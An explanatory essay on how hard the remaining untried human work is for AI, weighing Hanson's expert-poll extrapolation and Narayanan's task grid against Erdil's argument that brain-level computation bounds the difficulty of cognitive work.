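# Whether harder tasks for AI remain untried, and how to estimate how much work is left to automate

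## What it means for a task to be hard or untried

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many kinds of work that experts once thought they couldn't do, and researchers, employers and governments want to know how much of the rest AI will do. Nobody has measured how well AI systems do most of that remaining work. Forecasters therefore extrapolate from the tasks AI has done. They disagree about what the evidence shows, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because the words "hard" and "untried" each have several meanings.

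Two results from November 2026 illustrate the puzzle. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the pattern of the prime numbers, as Torres reported in *No. 035* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track. In the same month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday work from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch's index of AI capability. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, opens with the AI researcher Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it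 could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston.

### Tasks, benchmarks and the frontier

A task, such as reviewing a lease or drawing a chart, is a unit of work with a recognisable result. An occupation is a set of tasks. The usual inventory of American work is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks.

An AI system can do many tasks without being able to do any one occupation. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the newest models are "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But Mollick adds that even fully meeting that standard would not cover most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

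A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It is saturated when the top systems score so high that the scores no longer separate them. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes one of Epoch's benchmarks, which uses the video game Slay the Spire. At the game's base difficulty, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games, and by October 2026 GPT-6 Astra was winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, the same model won 17%, and the best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%. The benchmark is therefore close to saturation at the base difficulty but far from it at the hardest, even though the game and its rules are the same. When a benchmark is saturated, researchers need a new test, but AI has not necessarily mastered the field they drew the old one from.

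The automation frontier is the boundary between tasks AI can do to an acceptable standard without human help and tasks it cannot. Its position depends on what counts as acceptable. In Epoch's October 2026 test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every output would have needed revision or been sent straight back if an employee had submitted it, so all of those tasks lay outside the frontier. A simpler charting task was already inside it. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, so the researchers dropped that task from the test.

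### Four things that "not yet attempted" can mean

Strictly, a task is untried if nobody has tested an AI system on it in a way that would show whether the system succeeds. But when people say "AI hasn't done that yet," they could be describing any of four situations.

In the simplest case, a task is untried because nobody has run the test. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and planned a service that would alert equipment sellers to park and water projects before they went out to bid. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He then stopped the experiment because he worried that customers would pay for a poor service.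 The model might have run the business well, but that remains untried because Mollick tested only the planning.

A benchmark can omit whole industries because of its designers' priorities. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) left government and real estate out of their 206-task benchmark because they wanted to follow the fields where the most capable models will matter most. An industry missing from one benchmark is not necessarily untried, since another benchmark may cover it.

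A second possibility is that AI has passed a test but people still don't use it for the work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from across the US economy, while AI's effect on the economy stayed muted. This gap has at least two explanations. Firms may be slow to adopt AI for work it can do, or the test tasks may be tidier than the jobs they represent. The essay leans toward the second explanation. If that is right, some of the "tested" work is still untried in the strict sense.

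Some tasks remain untried because nobody has stated them precisely enough to test. Second Thoughts gives Kathy Pham's example of planning a child's summer. The planner has to learn what the child likes, find out which camps have places, and fit the result around friends, relatives and other carers, with perhaps hundreds of constraints on ages, dates and start times. Some of this is easy to score, such as whether a camp takes seven-year-olds. But before anyone could run a test, they would also have to decide how many questions the parents will put up with, when a guess is good enough, and what makes one summer better than another.

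Finally, the work may not exist yet, or may be more than any person can do. Hardly anyone supervised a crowd of AI agents a few years ago, so an inventory of office work from 2020 would not have listed that task. It is now a bottleneck at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a human to respond. As an example of something hard for people and AI alike, the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star to collect its energy. Whether to count such work as "remaining" is a choice that will affect any estimate of the remaining share.

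### Three things that "hard" can mean

People often call a task hard when it takes a person a long time, but such a task can be easy for a machine. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers. This would take a person weeks, and the answer would almost certainly contain mistakes. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more such pairs in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Each multiplication takes only a few million very simple steps, but human brains are bad at long runs of simple steps.

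A task may also be hard because it takes a machine a great deal of computation. Newman's example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Newman could usually get the key idea in five to ten seconds. OpenAI spent about $2,900 per puzzle running its o3 model to reach the best score on record as of February 2025. Newman expected the cost to fall rapidly, so a figure like this is only useful with its date.

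The difficulty of some computational problems is better established. Computer scientists have shown that thousands of problems are "NP-complete", which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds an exact answer quickly in every case. The time needed can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives these as examples of problems that will probably always be hard for AI, and adds that researchers work on easier, approximate versions instead. People have no quick exact method either, and they also settle for a decent approximation when they plan a delivery route or a school timetable. The existence of NP-complete problems therefore doesn't by itself identify work that people can do and machines can't.

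The remaining kind of difficulty is in defining a good result and checking whether one has it. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, includes a client called Anna who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that Anna would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale were delayed. To notice that omission, a marker has to know what Anna should have asked.

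When a task depends on taste, even the person grading the work may not know how to judge it. Fable 5.2 built Mollick a website about a famous literature course, and the first version was accurate but joyless. He could not always tell whether such lapses came from a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI.

The Riemann hypothesis was hard to prove, but success is easy to judge. It defeated mathematicians for more than a century and a half, yet its statement is exact, and Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all 17 million lines within about a day. Torres points out that checking a proof is different from understanding it, and nobody can yet explain this one by reading those lines. Still, no one has to argue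 about whether the proof succeeded, as they might with a summer plan.

### Moravec's paradox and the AI effect

Some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse, so human difficulty can mislead us about machines. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained the difference by evolution. Animals have been evolving sight and movement for something like a billion years, so people do these things superbly and without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so on this account it feels difficult because we are new to it, not because it is difficult in itself.

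*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would rate how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI, and check whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. Researchers have instead mostly discussed the tasks that interest them. That leaves out tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, which programmers deal with routinely, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, where there is little progress to discuss. The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for machines, like football, or the reverse, like searching the web, so the paradox has to look true among them. If the objection is sound, Moravec's paradox describes which tasks get researchers' attention, and it is little help with the many tasks they have ignored.

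People also tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". Newman gives the example of chess. Now that software beats every human player, he writes, we say that it "isn't really thinking", because it doesn't play the way we do. He compares this to saying that an aeroplane, which is faster than any sprinter, isn't "really running". The complaint may have some merit, since a program that wins at chess by a different method may not be able to do anything else a grandmaster can. But if we remove each task from the list of hard ones as soon as a machine does it, the list will only ever contain tasks that machines can't do. To know whether AI has made progress on hard tasks, we need a list written beforehand.

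### Two opposed inferences

Much of the argument about remaining work comes down to two inferences. One starts from past surprises:

1. Experts judged certain tasks to be well beyond AI.
2. AI systems went on to do those tasks.
3. The tasks that remain are not different in kind, so whatever worked on the earlier ones will work on them.
4. Therefore AI will do the remaining tasks too.

The third premise is the one in doubt. Few people deny that the surprises happened. Newman lists recognising objects in photographs, common-sense reasoning problems and the bar exam as tasks at which people had comfortably beaten machines not long before. He also notes that many benchmark scores rose quickly from near zero to near the maximum, and wonders whether AI might improve as quickly at raising a child or running a company. He suspects that those are a different sort of challenge, but says that nobody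 really knows.

The opposing inference starts from the order in which researchers tried things:

1. Researchers tried AI first on the most reachable tasks, those with a clear statement and an answer they could score cheaply.
2. What makes a task easy to state and score also makes it easier for AI to do.
3. So the tasks AI has done are an easy sample of human work.
4. Therefore the tasks that remain are harder.

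There is a fair case for the first premise, at least for recent benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark has to run automatically, quickly and often, which confines its designers to clean tasks with definite answers. The second premise, that tasks that are easy to score are also easy for AI, is more doubtful. Second Thoughts offers some support for it by pointing out that developers can most easily train a system where success is easy to measure. But a task can be easy to score and still hard for AI. The ARC puzzles were simple to mark but very expensive to solve, and early researchers took up chess partly because they thought it among the hardest things people did. And if testers skip some work because it seems dull or not worth the money, the untested work may include a good deal that AI could already do.

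The two conclusions are compatible. The remaining tasks could be harder than the ones AI has done, and AI could still do all of them later. The second conclusion would undermine the first only if some of the remaining tasks were to remain too hard for AI, which depends on how hard the hardest human work is.

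## The case that much harder work remains

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that most fields of AI have moved slowly and so have a long way to go. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that AI's famous successes come from a narrow selection of tasks, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Hanson's argument yields a rough date, but Narayanan thinks nobody has a reliable way to produce one.

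### Hanson's extrapolation

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability methods in AI, and thought about how far the field had come over the previous 21 years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true of the video, and only 7.9% as describing an important event in it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" because he knew how hard the problem was.

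He guessed that in twenty years the areas he knew best had come "about 5-10% of the distance toward human level abilities", with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and keeps up the same pace, it needs *T*/*f* years in total, of which *T*/*f* − *T* remain.

- At 10% in 20 years, the time left is 20/0.10 − 20 = 180 years.
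- At 5% in 20 years, it is 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years.

Hanson put his conclusion more loosely, as "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". Over the next five years he asked other experts the same question when he met them, and added their answers to the post. The last column below applies the formula to some of those answers.

| Expert | Subfield | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
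|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
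| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson asked for answers about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. This rule is a strength of the poll because it guards against redefining a field in hindsight around AI's successes and then reporting that the field did well.

### Why the same method also gives 36 years

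*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by the research group AI Impacts, analyzes the answers of about 15 of Hanson's experts. Their median wait is 372 years from 2020, which is what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies. But when AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, the 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years.

Hanson pointed out that, unlike AI Impacts, he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter to its own survey, the median rose to 142 years, though only eight people were left. Answers from researchers with less than ten years' experience implied 24 years.

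The gap could arise because newcomers are too easily impressed, but it could also arise if everyone judged correctly and progress had sped up. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five, leaving 88%. A researcher who saw all twenty years would calculate an average of 0.6% a year and expect the rest to take another 147 years. One who arrived for the last five would calculate 2% a year and expect another 44. They agree about what happened, but if the faster pace continues, the veteran's forecast will be worse because it includes the slower years.

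There were signs of such a speed-up at the time. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's poll, only four of the nine people who commented on the pace reported acceleration, but they included the last three to comment, in 2015 and 2016, who all placed it within the previous five years.

Later events suggest that progress accelerated, at least for language. Cardie's figure amounts to 1% a year, which would put language processing about a third of the way to human level in 2026, and Kautz's would put it about 15% of the way. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval by February 2026, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. GDPval omits much of what people do with language, but a system only a third of the way to human level is unlikely to have matched experts on it. These results are much weaker evidence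 about robotic grasping, where a straight-line projection may have been more accurate.

The sample is another weakness. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described the respondents as people Hanson "happened to ask". Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that such a small group might have come mostly from subfields where progress was slow, or might have been hard to impress.

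I would worry more about the distance itself, which nobody can measure.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches researchers more about what human-level ability involves, so the goal seems to get farther away as they approach it. This could help Hanson's case, because if the experts of 2012 underestimated the distance, they had covered a smaller share of it than they thought. But it also means that the 5% was only a rough estimate, and a small error in it changes the forecast a lot. A figure of 4% would have given 480 years, and 8% would have given 230.

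Asking researchers directly for a date doesn't settle the matter. The 2016 respondents gave a median of 40 years, which points to 2056, the same year as the estimate of 36 years from 2020. Hanson replies that such dates are unreliable because they shift with the wording. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he noted that researchers expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to do almost everything. He thinks people become overconfident in simple theories about distant, abstract things, and he puts more trust in veterans' knowledge of their own fields. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little.

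### Small steps and steady automation

A long average wait doesn't by itself rule out human-level AI arriving early. Hanson's argument against an early arrival depends on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI needed only one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year would be 1 in 200, which Hanson grants would be high enough to prepare for. If it needs a great many small advances, the total wait might be 180 to 220 years, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically nil.

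Hanson thinks the second picture fits the history of innovation. Citations to academic papers follow a similar pattern in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, was a large advance, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also recalled earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when people pointed to impressive demonstrations as proof that things were now different.

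Even if research progresses smoothly, success at a task can arrive abruptly, just as a student whose marks rise by two points a term goes from failing to passing in a single term. The models' rapid improvement at Slay the Spire, for example, need not have come from a single great discovery. Citations are also a rather indirect guide to what machines can do, because they measure how much attention researchers pay to an idea.

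Hanson also argues that computing power can grow exponentially while job automation advances at a constant rate. This could happen if jobs differ enormously in the computing they need, so that each doubling of computing power makes roughly the same number of jobs possible to automate. The notes for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution list steady automation despite exponential computing as a topic and link to his essay *No Recent Automation Revolution*. He and Keller Scholl studied job automation from 1999 to 2019. That period ended before large language models came into wide use, so the study is evidence about earlier kinds of automation and doesn't show whether the pace has changed since.

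### The bet on common sense

The writer Calum Chace argued in *The Economic Singularity* that machines would leave most people without paid work within a few decades. He cited the AI researcher Geoff Hinton, who said in May 2015 that he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. In his review of the book, Hanson offered 50-to-1 odds against "full human level common sense AI" in that time, staking $5,000 against Chace's $100. The offer makes sense only if Hanson put the chance below 100/5,100, or about 2%.

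Chace accepted in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. They agreed on July 23, 2026 as the date and on David Wood, whom both knew and trusted, as the judge. That date has passed, and there seems to be no public record of a ruling.

Wood's job would not be easy, because the two men never specified a test. One reader objected at the time that "full human level" was a much higher standard than Hinton had probably meant, and added that AI with only rudimentary common sense might still transform the economy. So Hanson could win the bet and still be wrong about how soon AI will take over a large part of human work.

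### Narayanan's grid

Hanson relies on what experts think of their own fields. Narayanan asks why researchers take up some problems and leave others alone. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses, measuring the brightness of an image | Playing football |
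| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting share prices, reading undeciphered ancient scripts, building a Dyson sphere |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and AI or hard for both, since the easy ones are already solved and the hard ones yield almost no progress. Narayanan says that some of the hard tasks attract junk research, which others soon debunk. Football appeals to researchers more because people can play it, which shows that the skill is possible, and because it is a good test of progress. Web search gets attention because companies earn a lot from tools that do what people do badly.

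If he is right, most of what we hear about AI comes from half of the grid. There might be very many tasks that are hard for both, or very many that are easy for both, and a forecaster who looked only at the problems researchers had chosen would never find out. Since we can't tell which group is larger just from knowing that both are neglected, the grid gives us a reason to distrust extrapolation from past successes but doesn't show that the remaining work is harder.

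A task can also be hard for people without being one that only people can do. Fund managers try to predict share prices and record companies try to pick hits, and both often fail. A machine could take over their work without solving the problem, as long as it failed no more often than they do and cost less.

It is clear that nobody has built a Dyson sphere, but progress on Narayanan's other examples would be harder to recognise. A trader who could predict share prices would have good reason to keep the method secret, and if other traders copied it, prices would adjust until it stopped working. A proposed reading of an ancient script may be impossible to confirm if too little of the writing survives. A song's success depends partly on what listeners tell one another about it after its release. In these three cases, some of the necessary information is missing, and a more capable AI would lack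 it too.

Other problems have moved out of the group that is hard for both people and AI. The Riemann hypothesis was as hard for AI as for people, as far as anyone knew, until Claude produced a proof in November 2026. Narayanan's own qualification, "as far as anyone knows", is important because a task may belong in that group only because nobody has yet tried it with a good enough system.

### What NP-completeness does and doesn't establish

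Narayanan also expects NP-complete problems to stay hard for AI, but the mathematics supports only the narrower claim that the time needed to solve the worst cases grows rapidly as the problem gets larger. Even this relies on the widely held but unproved belief that no fast general method exists. An individual case of a given size may still be easy.

Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. With 20 cities there are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 61 quadrillion, which is too many to try one by one. A standard method that remembers the best partial routes needs roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or about 420 million, which an ordinary laptop can manage. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so the method fails for a few hundred cities, but it works for a driver with 20 deliveries.

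Hanson's poll contains an even better example of machines catching up with people on a problem that is hard in theory. Constraint satisfaction means finding an arrangement that obeys a set of rules, such as an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. The general problem is NP-complete, yet Faltings told Hanson that AI had passed human ability at it twenty years earlier, and Kautz said that it had by then reached human level.

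### Closed and open domains

Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains is a better argument. A closed domain, such as chess, has a complete set of rules. In an open domain, such as law or scientific research, something nobody wrote down in advance may matter. Moravec took encouragement from STRIPS, a 1970s program that could plan how to stack blocks. Programs like it worked in narrow settings with fixed rules but broke down on real problems. IBM's Watson later did very well in demonstrations but disappointed people who tried to use it elsewhere.

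According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, open-ended reasoning needs common-sense knowledge, and AI that could replace human expertise in law or science is "still very much unsolved". Narayanan suggests two possible causes. One is that a chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which moves won, but AI can't get such quick and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. The other is that, in medicine, AI can't reason past the limits of existing knowledge.

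The evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in a closed domain, where a computer could check every step. Everyday work at Epoch was more open, and in November none of the six models in Hong's trial met the standard for employees. Epoch AI compares the usual choice of benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, because researchers have mostly measured progress where it is easy to measure.

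Several groups have begun to test AI on messier work. Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do about everything people can).

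Still, models in October 2026 already met an average of 65% of the requirements in Epoch's trial, so AI can do some of the work in open domains. The causes Narayanan proposes also limit people. A lawyer gets slow and unreliable feedback on her arguments, and a doctor can't know medicine that no one has discovered. If these causes limit both people and AI, they are a reason to doubt that AI will become far better than experts at law or medicine. They don't explain why AI should remain worse than experts, and AI that only equalled them could do their work.

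Narayanan replies that he doesn't claim to know what AI will be unable to do. He warns against counting on slow progress in robotics, for instance, because computer vision was once a standard example of something hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains large networks on many examples, made machines dramatically better at recognizing objects in pictures. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s but lacked suitable chips. The improvement in vision is awkward for Hanson because it was large and began at about the time he was reporting no acceleration.

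### What Hanson and Narayanan say now

Hanson may have shortened his estimate somewhat. In 2019 he expected to wait at least a century. His interview on The Cognitive Revolution is undated but covers large language models, and its listed topics include full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. They also include the claim that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict AI's performance in the economy.

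He has also come to think there may be a deadline. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, and innovation to "grind to a halt" with it, perhaps for many centuries. Cheap human-level AI could prevent the halt by replacing the missing people, but only if it came early enough. On this view, somewhat slower research could delay full automation by centuries, because the research might stop before it is finished.

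In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and said "We're not AI skeptics." He expects jobs to change radically. But he argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because firms and institutions take a long time to turn an invention into something they can use. Electricity, for example, took forty years to replace steam in factories. He made an exception for some future break with past patterns, such as AI systems that improve themselves, a possibility he takes seriously.

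In October, Unger and Narayanan (2026) went further in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, calling some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on both technical and economic grounds. They would rather see researchers build systems that make people more capable. Their economic objection could hold even if AI could do every task, since a firm may still find it cheaper or more useful to keep people involved. Their technical objection holds only if some work remains too hard for machines, and neither Narayanan's grid nor Hanson's arithmetic identifies work that must remain so.

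## The case that the difficulty of human work has a limit

People do all their mental work with a brain, and a brain has limited resources. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that such work therefore can't be endlessly hard for machines. If a brain can review a lease, a machine with the same resources and the right way of using them could too. The argument applies to Narayanan's open domains as well as chess, since lawyers and scientists also work with brains.

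The idea is older than modern AI. Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote him alongside the philosopher David Chalmers, who reasoned that if evolution could produce human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce it too, and before long. The claim about timing needs separate support, since medieval engineers could see from birds that flight was possible but were still centuries away from having an engine.

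The argument assumes that a powerful enough computer could, in principle, do any mental task a brain can. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, starts from this assumption and asks only how powerful the computer would have to be. Anyone who thinks that minds do something no computer can reproduce will reject the argument, regardless of how much computation the brain turns out to perform.

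### Four conditions that would be enough

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) lists four things that together should be enough to build a neural network that does any cognitive task a brain does. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections.

1. Computing power to run the network: about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
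2. Computation to train it: about 10²⁴ operations in total.
3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which some kind of evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ operations.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

Erdil derived the running speed in an earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and he treats a firing as roughly one operation. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about the raw computing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

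The training figure is the running speed multiplied by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is 30 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 seconds, or about 946 million, which Erdil rounds to a billion:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The largest AI training runs passed that total in about 2023.

This sum would leave out most of the training if evolution had done it, but Erdil argues from the size of the genome that evolution designed the learning algorithm and each person does the training after birth. At one byte per synapse, a brain would hold 100 terabytes of information. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, some of which we share with plants, so it can't specify the strength of each connection. It has room for the brain's general layout, its rules for learning and some instincts.

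Erdil thinks developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data. He estimates that leading systems use more computation than a human brain and far more data, yet still do worse than people in many fields. He infers that their algorithms must be inferior.

The conditions are sufficient only together, so meeting three of them guarantees nothing. None is strictly necessary. For example, a developer with a worse algorithm can compensate with more computation, and Erdil expects the first human-level systems to work that way.

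*GATE* (2025), an economic model that Epoch built with Erdil, explicitly assumes that the hardest tasks to automate need about as much computation as a brain. The modellers start from 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3 × 10²² a year, and raise this to 10²⁴ a year because the brain is so efficient. They allow for a hundredfold error in either direction.

### How much computation a brain does

The hundredfold margin may be too small. Any figure for the brain's computing speed requires converting its activity into computer operations, because brains don't do arithmetic on numbers as computers do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including counting what the brain's cells do, scaling up from a part, such as the retina, whose job computers can already approximate, and using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per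 second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and explains that estimates vary because adding the processing in the cells' branches, and then the brain's slower chemical signals, raises the total by orders of magnitude. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ using its own model of the brain.

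These disagreements change where the limit lies but don't remove it. A large enough error, though, would change which conditions developers have met. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2024. If running the equivalent of a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips could have run four million. If it takes 10²¹, they could have run four, and training just one on a billion seconds of experience would have occupied every chip for about eight years. In that case, hardware might be what is missing, and Erdil's inference about algorithms would fail.

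Carlsmith thinks the case for lower figures is stronger. The existence proof only requires showing that some amount of computation is enough, which is easier than showing that a machine must have that much. But he warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

### Estimating the search for the algorithm

Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil reasons that it must take more than developers have used so far, which he puts between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. He sets the upper limit at 10⁴⁵, based on the physical limits on how much useful computation could have happened during evolution. He spreads the probability evenly "in log space" between the lower and upper limits, so that every tenfold increase in computation has the same chance of finding the algorithm.

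He expects the cumulative total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three tenfold steps. The chance of success is three divided by the number of steps in the whole range:

- Starting from 10³⁰: 3 / (45 − 30) = 3/15 = 20%.
- Starting from 10²⁶: 3 / (45 − 26) = 3/19, or about 16%.

Erdil halves the 20% in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm and spread the cost of training over every copy of a system.

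The upper limit can be disputed as too high or too low. It is the amount of computation that all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could power at the greatest efficiency physics allows. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead and got 2 × 10⁴⁰. They compare this with 10⁴¹ from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known 2020 forecast based on such biological comparisons. Cotra tried to count the computation that animals' nervous systems had actually done.

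However, Earth may have been lucky. Any creature that asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If it happens rarely, engineers might have to repeat evolution's search many times. Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this selection effect can't distort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) highlights their examples of octopuses, crows and elephants, which evolved some of the abilities behind intelligence separately from us. These examples avoid the selection effect because we would be here to ask the question even if those animals hadn't evolved these abilities.

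Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection is wholly or moderately defused, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. A table in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a version of the objection, attributed to Erdil, that could add as much as six orders of magnitude. If luck was involved, the algorithm would be harder to find, but the finished brain would still show what resources are enough to run it.

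The growth figure looks reasonable. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, spending would grow about 1,000-fold at Anthropic and 243-fold at OpenAI over five years, and each dollar also buys more computation as chips improve. The table shows how the 16% and 20% change when one assumption changes at a time.

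| Assumption | Starting from 10²⁶ | Starting from 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's own: upper limit 10⁴⁵, growth of 1,000 times | 16% | 20% |
| Growth of only 243 times | 13% | 16% |
| Upper limit 10⁴¹ | 20% | 27% |
| Upper limit 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 21% | 29% |
| Upper limit 10⁵¹, to allow for luck | 12% | 14% |

The result is fairly stable, but only because every row spreads the probability evenly in log space. If Erdil had spread it evenly over the operations themselves, going from 10³⁰ to 10³³ would cover about a trillionth of the range. That would be a strange assumption about research, because people improve on what they already have. Still, Erdil gives no evidence that algorithms are really spread evenly in log space, and offers the assumption as a cautious default for someone who can't narrow the range.

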